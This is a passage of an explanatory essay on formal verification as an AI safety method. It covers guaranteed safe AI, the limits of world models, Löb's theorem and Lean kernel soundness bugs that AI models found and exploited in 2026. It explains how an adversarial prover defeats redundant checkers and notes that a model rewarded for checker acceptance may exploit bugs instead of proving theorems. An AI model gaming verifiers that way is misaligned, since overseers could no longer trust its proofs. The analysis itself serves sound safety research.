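Muehlhauser concluded that no system is provably safe in the strongest sense, because nobody can be certain that the specification covers everything people care about or that the proof contains no mistake. He expected this problem to be even harder for "friendliness", MIRI's word for the property of having goals that are good for humanity, because specifying it involves a lot of philosophy. He still thought proofs were worth having, because they give people more confidence than they could have without them and work well alongside testing.

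### Two proposals for specifying safety

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim much more for proof. They want powerful hardware to run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets a given specification. AI systems would discover the algorithms, write the code and find the proofs. People would write the specifications, with help from AI, and would keep control of the proof checker. Nobody would then have to trust the AI that wrote the code, because the checker would verify its proof.

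They apply the idea to a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The design program, the DNA synthesiser, the drones and the chips running the AI would each require a proof of safety before operating. The attackers would have to defeat all these checks.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that this is the only path to controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states. So they reason that if a safety property of a computer can't be proved, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find that way.

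This is sound for an exact model of a finite computer, where a prover could in principle check every state. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, so the shortest proof of a true safety property may be too long to write down. A system can therefore be safe even if nobody can prove it. The theorem also covers only what is in the model, which did not include Rivest's attacker. The argument still supports the weaker conclusion that people without a proof do not know whether a flaw exists, while a capable opponent may be looking for one.

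Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more cautious programme called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. Without one, engineers can verify which outputs follow which inputs, but not what happens next.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

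The paper ranks ways of building the first two parts. For world models, level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a model of causes and probabilities that experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model that somebody has proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. For specifications, level 3 is a hand-written rule for a limited property, such as avoiding collisions, and level 7 encodes everything that humans might want in every situation. Engineers already write limited specifications for robots and medical devices, but nobody has come close to level 7.

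Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, adopted similar aims. ARIA's *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024) predicts that people will eventually build human-auditable models of the physical and social conditions of human flourishing. It also concedes that nobody yet has a technical solution for making powerful AI interact with the real world as intended.

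### Whether anybody can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson (2024) rejects these hopes, at least for the near term, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool showed that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, but it did not cover the parachute or the Martian surface. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites puts software at roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal verification, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash.

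Biology is much harder. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, which are more complicated, and Dickson argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effect on the body would require simulating all of it for years. The simulation would also need data to start from. In 2024 Google's scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so at that rate a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

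In a reply that appears alongside the essay, a critical reader objects that nobody proposed simulating bodies. The proposals concern narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain known pathogens. The synthesiser could check each order against a list of sequences that biologists have approved, and a proof could show that it makes only sequences on the list. That is an ordinary theorem about software and hardware. It doesn't cover the biologists' judgements about which sequences are safe, so it gives no protection against a harmful sequence they approved by mistake.

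Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that the world model can include a set of things a person might do, rather than predict what the person will do. The proof must then cover everything in the set. This avoids simulating minds, but a larger set leaves fewer claims that anybody can prove. If the set includes readers misusing any information they are given, no useful chatbot could meet this requirement.

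Critics object that the world is too complex to model. Proponents of such proofs reply that a dangerous AI would have to plan reliably in the same world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This does not show that people could write such a model down and audit it. A proof of safety also takes far more knowledge of the world than an attack does, because it has to rule out every route to harm and an attacker needs to find only one.

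They also say that a world model should state its own uncertainty, and they give a formula for doing so. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI stays safe for n steps according to the model. The AI then stays safe in the real world with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand and n is 1,000, this comes to 37%, the same figure as at the start of the argument for proof. Proof removes the compounding error from the AI's reasoning, but an imperfect world model reintroduces it. For 99% confidence over 1,000 steps, the model could be wrong only once in 100,000 steps.

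Imperfect models can still be very useful. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers, however, do not face an opponent who searches for loads their models got wrong. Dickson accepts that imperfect models give good estimates and objects only to calling them guarantees. His objection applies better to Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of what is "provably impossible", than to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition allows a limit on the probability of harm.

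Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the three-part scheme only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly which threats worry them. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps if a reader can spot a wrong assumption, as Rivest did, but much less if the model is too large for anybody to read.

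Dickson argues that even with a better model, a buyer who receives a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser still has to check that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden additions. Somebody using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine running it. He concludes that proofs about physical systems would also need continuous inspections.

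### Proofs about the inside of an AI

Much of this dispute concerns proofs about what an AI does to the world. Muehlhauser thinks Yudkowsky probably meant proofs about an AI's internal structure, which need a much smaller model.

| Claim | What the model has to contain |
|---|---|
| The program never writes outside its own memory | The program and the processor |
| No rewrite alters the part that evaluates goals | The program and its method of rewriting |
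| The system always takes the action that it rates as safest | The program and its method of rating |
| No action of the system injures anybody | The program, people and their surroundings |

Dickson's points about cells and brains apply to the bottom row and barely to the others. If the hardware works, a proof of any of the upper three claims holds whatever the outside world is like. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications that hold in all possible worlds highest on their scale, above even a world model derived from physics. The compounding argument requires only a claim like the one in the second row, that the goals survive each rewrite, so it does not depend on modelling the world.

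Internal claims also guarantee less. A system may preserve a badly chosen goal through a thousand rewrites, or take the action it rates as safest and be wrong about the consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule that a chatbot must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying this rule would not require modelling the consequences of advice, but it would require a reliable way to read the system's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands its internal workings.

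The same difficulty affects the second row, because a trained neural network has no labelled part that evaluates goals. Muehlhauser suggests that engineers might verify only the top layer of control in an AGI. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using AI tools to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, so the finished system would generally not be a neural network. They call this view controversial.

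### The falling cost of proof

For a long time, the strongest practical objection was the amount of labor required. After the seL4 team announced its proof in 2009, a reader commenting on *Proving a Computer Program's Correctness* (Schneier, 2009) calculated that the team had verified about 250 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, verifying an operating system of 50 million lines would take 200,000 person-years.

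Some people doubted that any amount of work would be enough to prove an AI design correct. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that such proofs were possible only for a fictitious AGI that needs impossibly large computing resources. He added that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories.

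*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that people can verify an enormous amount of software even though Church and Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can decide every mathematical statement. Their result rules out only a method that works for all statements. Engineers can also design a program with its proof in mind, so they don't have to verify whatever program they happen to find.

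Tegmark and Omohundro describe finding a proof as a search problem. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is easy, and a complete checker for the Metamath system takes 300 lines of Python. If a proof of length 2n splits into two independent halves, the search shrinks from about 2²ⁿ candidates to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, it shrinks from about a trillion candidates to about two million. They expected AI to become good at finding such splits.

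By 2026, Anthropic's Claude had written the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude took 11 days. Mathematicians had begun a project in 2024 to write such a proof and expected it to take years. Anthropic reports that the proof has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. It uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the AI agents produced about six billion tokens (word fragments) in writing it.

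The early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working well together. The agents succeeded after the researchers gave them a shared map of which theorems depended on which, so that each agent could choose a piece to prove. A researcher gave only occasional instructions about priorities. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but that matters less than usual because it has published the proof and anybody can check it with Lean. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads the 2024 project, confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

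Other mathematical results are now published with formal proofs. Cook notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI announced a proof about the equations of fluid flow and posted a Lean version at the same time.

Results for software are more mixed. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests of "vericoding", in which a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the code and the proof. The AI models succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. Dafny passes many proof steps to an automatic solver, which probably explains part of its lead. On tasks that supplied the code and required only the proof, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. The figures date from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

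Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project, with funding from the research organisation RAND, that is trying the same approach on software people already rely on. It aims to verify the WireGuard handshake as it stands in the Linux kernel, about 1,200 lines of code that would take nearly five person-years to verify at the 2009 rate. Galois is using the proof assistant Rocq, and the company Math, Inc. is attempting the same proof in Lean. They hope to finish in days or weeks, or else to document exactly where the tools fell short.

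The project aims to prove that the code follows the protocol and makes no memory errors. Whether the protocol keeps secrets is a separate question, and Dowling and Paterson answered it only for a version with an extra message. If difficult proofs took less work, engineers might have less need to make such changes to a design to make the proof easier.

### What cheap proofs leave to people

Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed for centuries about what it means. A program confirmed that the statement Claude proved matches the one already in Mathlib, so nobody needed to read the proof's 13 million lines to know what it establishes. Software engineers have no such library that defines "harmless", and the specification of a large program can be too long to check by eye.

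Dickson expected AI to help with theorem proving. He doubted that it would soon help as much with modelling the world or collecting data, where most of the problem remains unsolved after decades of expert work. The record so far fits his view, since the achievements of 2026 are proofs of statements that somebody had already written down precisely. AI can also draft specifications, but a person then has to judge, without help from a proof checker, whether the draft expresses what people want.

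Faster proving could make the problem worse, because people may examine the specification less closely when an AI produces a proof overnight than they did when they wrote proofs by hand. Engineers could use some of the time they save to test the specification, for example by trying to prove simple consequences that should follow from it.

### Löb's theorem and self-modifying systems

One obstacle would remain even if proofs took no effort to produce. Suppose an AI agent reasons in a formal system T and wants to build a more capable successor, which will take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. The agent cannot check all those actions in advance, because it would have to be as capable as its successor to predict them. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whenever T proves an action safe, the action is safe.

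Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, prevents the agent from proving this guarantee in T. It states that, for any statement P:

if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P

The agent can therefore obtain the guarantee only for statements that T already proves. If it could obtain the guarantee for every statement, including 0 = 1, T would prove 0 = 1. T would then be inconsistent, and its proofs would be worthless.

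Fallenstein and Soares discuss this obstacle in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). An agent can get around it by giving its successor a weaker formal system, which the agent's stronger system can prove sound. But each generation must then be weaker than the last. An agent that starts with 1,000 levels can approve a chain of 1,000 successors, the last of which can approve none. Fallenstein and Soares studied agents that rely entirely on formal proofs because proof was the best available model of how a system might reason about a successor it cannot predict in detail. They did not expect real agents to rely on proofs alone.

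*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) takes a more practical approach to self-modification, using a small programming language. The user's code is run by an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and can propose changes to that interpreter. A gate admits a change only if it comes with a proof, accepted by Lean's kernel, that everything that worked before still gives the same result.

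In Amin's example, the original interpreter assigns no meaning to the expression (2 3 4), which has a number where an operation should be. One proposed change would make the interpreter multiply the numbers, giving 24. The gate accepts this change because there is a proof that existing expressions keep their values, so (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because that change has no such proof.

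The system does not have to prove its own checker sound, because its builders trust Lean from outside the system. That avoids Löb's theorem as long as the checker stays fixed. Amin also lets a program change a gate's rules if another gate one level up approves, and lists the logic of repeated self-reference as an open question. The rule in the example is also much simpler than a rule about goals. It preserves whatever the original interpreter did, including its mistakes, so the gate would reject a correction to a wrong sum just as it rejects the change that doubles every result.

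## How far a machine-checked proof can be trusted

Yudkowsky's claim that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten depends on the proof checker, which is a program and can have bugs. For most of the history of proof checkers, users wanted to know whether their proofs were right. In 2026, AI models began to find false proofs that the checkers accepted, which tested the claim much harder than ordinary use had.

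### How a kernel accepts a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type, like the types that mark a value in a program as a number or a piece of text. A proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Lean's kernel checks the proof by working out the expression's type and comparing it with the statement.

Suppose h is a proof of p, and g is a proof of "if p, then q". The kernel has a rule for applying one expression to another, which says that if g has the type p → q and h has the type p, then g h has the type q. The kernel therefore accepts g h as a proof of q. If h proved some other statement, the kernel would reject g h. A long proof is an expression with a huge number of such parts.

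The two types often look different even when they mean the same thing. For example, a theorem may mention 4 where its proof produces 2 + 2. The kernel has to compute until the two match. Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, calls this comparison the least standard part of such a checker. In the worst case, the comparison could take an astronomically long time, so kernels use shortcuts. Several of the bugs below were in such shortcuts.

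Checking a proof takes far less work than the search that Tegmark and Omohundro describe, because the kernel checks only the one proof it is given. Lean's Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, lists a time of about 34 minutes for the official kernel to check all of Mathlib, which people spent years writing.

Peano Lab's course notes, *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, describe two ways to build a proof assistant around a kernel. In one, a theorem is a special kind of value that only a few trusted functions can create. In the other, which Lean and Rocq use, tactics produce a full written proof and a separate checker then checks it. The written proof can be stored, and anyone can check it again with a different program. Neither design is automatically sound, because one wrong rule in the kernel is enough to make it unsound.

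The standard defences are therefore to keep the kernel small, so that it has fewer places for bugs, and to have other people write a second checker. These seemed to be enough for Lean 3, and Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel throughout its release history. The developers of Lean 4 extended the kernel with faster arithmetic on large numbers and more flexible data types, and these extensions introduced soundness bugs.

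### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is nearly a century old, and nobody has proved it. It concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Repeating the rule from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof had no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a copy of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

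On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that cannot be proved. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a checker that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept any statement. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day.

The team then published a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Two unrelated bugs were involved. Lean's official kernel skipped a check on some parts of certain data-type definitions. Nanoda made that check, but elsewhere it failed to verify a name. The proof was arranged so that Lean's kernel never inspected an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof on the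 day Kumar published it.

Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs were discovered in the same month because models strong enough to find them had become available.

People who write ordinary Lean could not have run into the bug, because Lean's front end, which translates what they type, makes the check that the kernel skipped. To avoid the front end, someone has to write a metaprogram, which builds definitions and hands them straight to the kernel. Openwall (2026) warned in a security notice that projects could import false theorems this way from a Lean library that someone had tampered with. The notice quotes Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, who expected such cases to "keep happening" because AI models are so good at exploiting these bugs.

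### The other bugs of 2026

AI models had already begun to find such bugs. In March, Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for proofs of False and found seven in Rocq, but none in the official Lean kernel. Patrick Hulin later found a soundness bug in Lean with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for version 4.32.1, published on 22 July (Lean, 2026).

Hulin's bug was less serious than the Collatz bug because only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had more direct ways to cheat. Hulin's bug also did not affect comparator, the tool the Lean team recommends for checking proofs that might be dishonest. The Collatz bug did, as Lean (2026) acknowledged in the notes for version 4.32.2.

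On 10 August Lean (2026) listed a dozen changes to the kernel in version 4.33.0. Five fixed soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug, and a sixth fixed a possible soundness bug. Two of the five bugs affected people who used comparator without a second checker. Version 4.33.1 fixed more faults on 21 August (Lean 2026). The table lists the main faults from the four releases.

| Release | Fault | Check that still worked |
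|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Kernel allowed a stray variable in one kind of definition | Comparator |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Kernel skipped a check in some data-type definitions | Current version of nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Kernel's test of equality depended on earlier questions | Nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Kernel misjudged whether an expression was a statement | Probably Lean4Lean, but not nanoda |
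| 4.33.1, 21 August | A 32-bit counter in the runtime could overflow | Nanoda |

The equality bug came from a shortcut in the kernel, which recorded the expressions it had found equal and, if A equalled B and B equalled C, concluded that A equalled C. This inference is valid in mathematics, but the kernel's equality test is incomplete and sometimes fails to recognize two equal expressions, so its answer about A and C could depend on what it had compared before. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the bug after finding it with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent used it to build two different proofs of False.

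The fourth bug in the table is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a second checker, because both the official kernel and nanoda accepted the same false proof. The Lean team fixed it and then found a copy of the faulty code in another part of the kernel. OpenAI's models had produced an exploit for this bug too.

Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson, Isabelle's creator, refused to gloat about the Collatz case because people have found them in Isabelle and another might turn up any day.

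### Whether length makes a difference

None of these false proofs relied on small errors accumulating over many steps. Gopinathan's proof of False was short and got through because of one skipped check. These cases support Yudkowsky's point that a checked proof does not become less reliable with every step.

But some bugs appear only at very large sizes. The overflow in the runtime needs a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, and Carneiro found another bug that needs an enormous expression. To save time, Lean stored a summary of the variables in each expression in a field of 20 bits, which can count to about a million. An expression nested about 17 million levels deep made the calculation overflow. The program reported an error but continued with the value 0, which meant that the expression had no variables, and this led to a contradiction. Like the binary search of the 1980s,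 the kernel was correct for any size its programmers had in mind. A proof written in good faith is very unlikely to reach such a size, though AI models now write proofs far longer than any written by people.

An exploit is also easier to hide in a longer proof. Anyone can spot something odd in a ten-line proof, but nobody will read one as long as Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Two checkers and a prover that looks for their bugs

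Suppose each of two checkers accepts one bad proof in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept the same bad proof is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

This is the usual reason for checking a proof twice, but it fails if the checkers share a bug, as majority voting failed for Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. If one bad proof in 10,000 exploits the shared bug, at least that many get through both checkers, which is a hundred times the calculated rate.

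The estimate fails more completely when somebody is looking for bad proofs that pass. An honest prover tries to find out whether the theorem is true, and its mistakes are unrelated to the checker's bugs, whereas an adversarial prover tries to get the checker to accept. A prover can be adversarial without being malicious. For example, an AI model that is rewarded during training whenever the checker accepts its proof gets the same reward for exploiting a bug as for proving the theorem.

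An adversary can attack the two checkers one at a time. It needs about 1,000 attempts to find a fault in the first and another 1,000 for the second, and it can then try to build one proof that uses both faults, as in the Collatz disproof. Trying bad proofs at random until one got past both checkers would take about a million attempts.

| Number of checkers | Attempts, if one random proof must pass them all | Attempts, if the adversary finds each fault separately |
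|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 million | 2,000 |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ | 5,000 |

The right-hand column shows the worst case for the defender, because an adversary cannot always exploit two faults in one proof. This case also requires every checker to have a fault. An extra checker still helps, but it may only add to the adversary's work rather than multiply it, as the defender expected. The adversary can also test proofs in private, since the checkers are public, and a proof that passes once will pass every time on the same versions.

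Cook's view that soundness bugs hardly matter in practice holds only for honest provers, since several people have now used AI models to find such bugs. An exploit works only until somebody fixes the bug, and a stored proof can be rechecked with later checkers. Rechecking is useful for a mathematical theorem, but less so for an AI design that went into operation as soon as its proof passed.

### Proofs that rely on compiled code

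Some proofs require a lot of computation, such as checking millions of cases. The kernel can do this step by step, but slowly. Lean therefore offers a shortcut that compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and takes the answer as an axiom. The compiler then becomes part of the trusted base.

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits presented an invalid proof, a few lines long, that Lean marked as correct, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The proof uses a function that extracts a piece of a text. For a piece at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition returns an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole original. Using both ways of evaluating the function, Lean could prove that the piece was both empty and not empty. Fermat's Last Theorem followed from this contradiction, as any other statement would have.

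The company found the fault while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The function's logical definition and its compiled code did not match, and the proof relied on both. The false answer came from the compiled code. The kernel used the logical definition correctly, so this was not a kernel bug. A fix for the related memory problem was merged about three hours after the report, and the mismatch itself was gone after five days.

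A careful reader could have spotted the trick without knowing about the bug. Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on, and the list for this proof included a fourth axiom besides the three that mathematicians normally use, which showed that the proof relied on compiled code. This warning did not always appear. Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, wrote a function that returns true or false at random and evaluated it twice with compiled code. One time in four, the first answer was false and the second true, which gave a contradiction. Lean listed no axioms for that proof. Carneiro proposed making compiled evaluation an axiom so that it would always appear in the list.

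Fixing individual functions can't make the shortcut safe in general, because Lean lets programmers attach compiled code to a function without proving that the code matches the logical definition. Carneiro therefore calls the shortcut "unsound by design", and Mathlib avoids it completely. It is sensible to reject a proof from an unknown source if it uses the extra axiom.

### Dozens of kernels

After the Collatz case, the Lean team promised to invest in more independent checkers. By late November 2026, its Kernel Arena listed 36 entries, including several versions of the same checkers. Programmers wrote them in languages as different as Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The fastest checks Mathlib in about a minute.

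The arena tests each checker on 97 invalid proofs. Most checkers, including the official kernel and nanoda, accept none of them, though some decline part of the test. Nine accept at least one, and the worst accepts six.

These results also show that the checkers' errors are far from independent. Six of the nine accept the same invalid proof. Some of the six are closely related, but the checkers still fail together far more often than they would by chance. Certain rules in Lean's logic are easy to get wrong, and programmers working separately get them wrong in the same way.

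A perfect score doesn't show that a checker is sound, because the test set can contain only kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of. New exploits can be added to the set as they are found, so a checker that passes is at least protected against the old ones. Only a proof that the checker follows the rules would fully protect against new ones.

### Proving the checker correct

Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a checker for Lean, written in Lean so that Lean can also be used to prove things about it. It can check all of Mathlib. In Carneiro's comparison, it took 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Carneiro has proved that its main functions are correct. For instance, if the checker reports that an expression has a certain type, the rules of Lean's logic give it that type.

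Even before it was finished, the effort revealed the bug with the 20-bit field, when Carneiro failed to prove a theorem about the field and worked backwards to find out why. No test had exposed the bug. Tests rarely expose soundness bugs, because they tend to occur in cases the developer never considered.

The proof still has large gaps. It does not cover data-type definitions, where the Collatz bug was, or the step that adds a new theorem to the ones already accepted. Parts of it also rest on conjectures about Lean's logic that Carneiro believed he had proved in earlier work, until he found an error in the argument. Lean4Lean also closely follows the official kernel's code, so a proof about Lean4Lean is good evidence for the official kernel too, but the two share mistakes. Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug because it copied the official kernel's treatment of data types.

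In the arena, Lean4Lean rejects all 97 invalid proofs but also seven valid ones. Rejecting a valid proof is a safe error, and it is consistent with Lean4Lean's correctness proof, which guarantees only that any proof the checker accepts is valid.

### What Gödel's theorem rules out

If somebody filled all the gaps, Lean would have proved that Lean4Lean follows the rules of Lean's logic. But Lean can never prove that the rules themselves are consistent, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

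This follows from applying Löb's theorem to the statement 0 = 1 in a formal system T. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", or that T is consistent. So if T proves that it is consistent, T also proves 0 = 1 and is therefore inconsistent.

A proof of consistency has to come from a system with stronger assumptions. Carneiro's earlier work showed that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent after adding certain very large infinite sets. A similar limit applies to higher-order logic (HOL), the logic behind Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light. Without an axiom that infinite collections exist, HOL has finite models, and ordinary HOL can prove it consistent. For HOL with that axiom, *HOL in HOL* (2026) relies on formal work that assumes a universe of sets. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) notes that researchers expect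 to need an extra axiom to build a model of HOL inside HOL.

The limit set by Gödel's theorem matters little to engineers. A system's proof of its own consistency would tell them little, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. The limit also did not cause the bugs of 2026. The postmortem describes the Collatz bug as a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Gödel's theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a program implements a given set of rules, and such a proof would have ruled out the skipped check.

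### A checker verified down to machine code

Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light, goes furthest in this direction. HOL Light has a very small kernel, but the original version runs on the programming language OCaml, and *Developments in Formal Proofs* describes two ways OCaml could undermine even a correct kernel. A program could defeat the language's type system, or it could edit the text of a theorem after the kernel has accepted it, so that the theorem states something nobody proved.

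In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar rebuilt the system in CakeML, a language with an exact mathematical definition and a verified compiler. They proved that every theorem output by the program's machine code is valid in higher-order logic. Candle includes the compiler, so users can write and run their own tactics without losing this guarantee. If the proof's assumptions hold, a hostile metaprogram like the ones that fooled Lean could not make Candle output an invalid theorem.

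Those assumptions include the soundness of another proof assistant, HOL4. The team verified Candle in HOL4, as CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* reports, so a soundness bug in HOL4's kernel could in principle have let through a false proof about Candle. This risk is smaller than it would be with an adversarial prover, because the researchers who wrote the proof wanted to know whether Candle was sound, and an honest mistake would have had to hit a bug in HOL4 by accident. An AI model that attacks Candle today cannot go back and change that proof. An honest proof in an unverified checker can therefore justify trust in a verified checker, which can then check proofs from an adversary.

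Most of the large AI-written proofs of 2026 are in Lean, and Candle can't check them because Lean uses a different logic. Nobody has yet proved Lean's kernel correct down to the machine code. Even for Candle, the theorem describes what the machine code does on a mathematical model of a processor. It doesn't cover a real processor that departs from the model, for instance because a bit flips during a proof check.

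## The idealised machine that a proof describes

Candle's theorem stops at a mathematical model of a processor. Other proofs stop higher up, at a model of the C language, or go further down, to a circuit design. But even the most detailed of these models omits most of what happens inside a chip, and the system's safety sometimes depends on what is omitted.

### What each layer leaves out

A programming language defines the result of a line such as "level = reading × 100", but not the time it takes or the power it uses. Even the result depends on how the proof's model of the machine treats numbers. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-Arduino*, point out that open-source verifiers for industrial controllers assume unbounded integers, although many cheap boards store integers in 16 bits, which limits them to a maximum of 32,767. Suppose an alarm should sound when the level passes 30,000.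 In the model, a reading of 700 gives 70,000 and the alarm sounds, but on the board the result wraps round to 4,464 and the alarm stays silent.

A model of the machine needs realistic inputs as well as correct arithmetic. Dantas and colleagues checked 123 real programs for 16-bit overflow while letting each sensor return any 16-bit number. The verifier reported faults in 54 programs, but all were false alarms because the board's sensor inputs range only from 0 to 1,023. The alarms disappeared once the model included that limit. The check found no genuine overflow, so such faults are probably rare.

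A correct compiler preserves a program's results, but it may change anything that isn't defined as a result in the language. For example, programmers often overwrite a password with zeros after using it. The rules of the language allow an optimising compiler to delete that step, leaving the password in memory, because the program never reads the zeros.

The compiler outputs instructions from the processor's instruction set, which defines what each instruction does to memory and to the registers, the processor's own small stores. Real processors also have caches, which keep copies of recently used data. Reading from a cache can be a hundred times faster than reading from main memory, but the instruction set specifies only which value the program gets. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, notes that instruction sets leave out timing intentionally. This lets the same program run on fast and slow chips.

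Engineers describe the processor itself in a language such as Verilog. This layer does include caches and time, which is measured in clock ticks. On each tick, storage cells called flip-flops take on new values, each 0 or 1. The description omits voltages. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, add that it cannot cover manufacturing variation, power or temperature unless engineers build further models of them.

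On a chip that runs at one gigahertz, a signal has one nanosecond to get from one flip-flop to the next. A signal that takes 0.9 nanoseconds on a new, cool chip might take 1.1 on a hot or worn one, and the flip-flop could then store the wrong bit. A chip's power draw also varies with the data it is handling, so an attacker who measures the power can sometimes work out a secret key. Chip designers measure these effects and leave safety margins.

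### How refinement connects two layers

A lower layer refines an upper one if it does only what the upper one allows. For example, the specification of an operating system's scheduler might let it choose any program that is ready to run. A more detailed design keeps the ready programs in a list ordered by priority and picks the first. The C code stores that list as records in memory, each containing the address of the next.

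To prove that the design refines the specification, engineers define a relation R between their states. Here, R holds when the design's list contains exactly the programs in the specification's set. The engineers then show that every step preserves R. If s is a state of the lower layer, σ is a state of the upper layer and an arrow stands for one step, they have to prove:

if R(s, σ) and s → s′, then there is some σ′ with σ → σ′ and R(s′, σ′)

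Suppose the set is {A, B, C} and the list is B, A, C. The design runs B and takes it off the list. The specification allows this because B is in the set, and removing it leaves {A, C}, which matches the remaining list. The specification also allows running A or C, but a refinement need not use every permitted choice. If every step matches in this way and the starting states match, every run of the design matches a run that the specification allows.

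Refinement proofs can be chained. If the C code refines the design and the design refines the specification, then each step of the C code has a matching step in the design, which has a matching step in the specification. The C code therefore refines the specification, and a reader of the final theorem can ignore the design. This works only if both proofs use exactly the same description of the design.

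Refinement does not preserve some properties. A program that hangs immediately never does anything forbidden, so engineers also have to prove that their program finishes. Refinement can also break secrecy. Suppose a specification lets a program print any digit from 0 to 9. A program that always prints the last digit of the user's PIN refines that specification, because every digit it prints is allowed, but it reveals part of a secret.

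### What the seL4 theorem states

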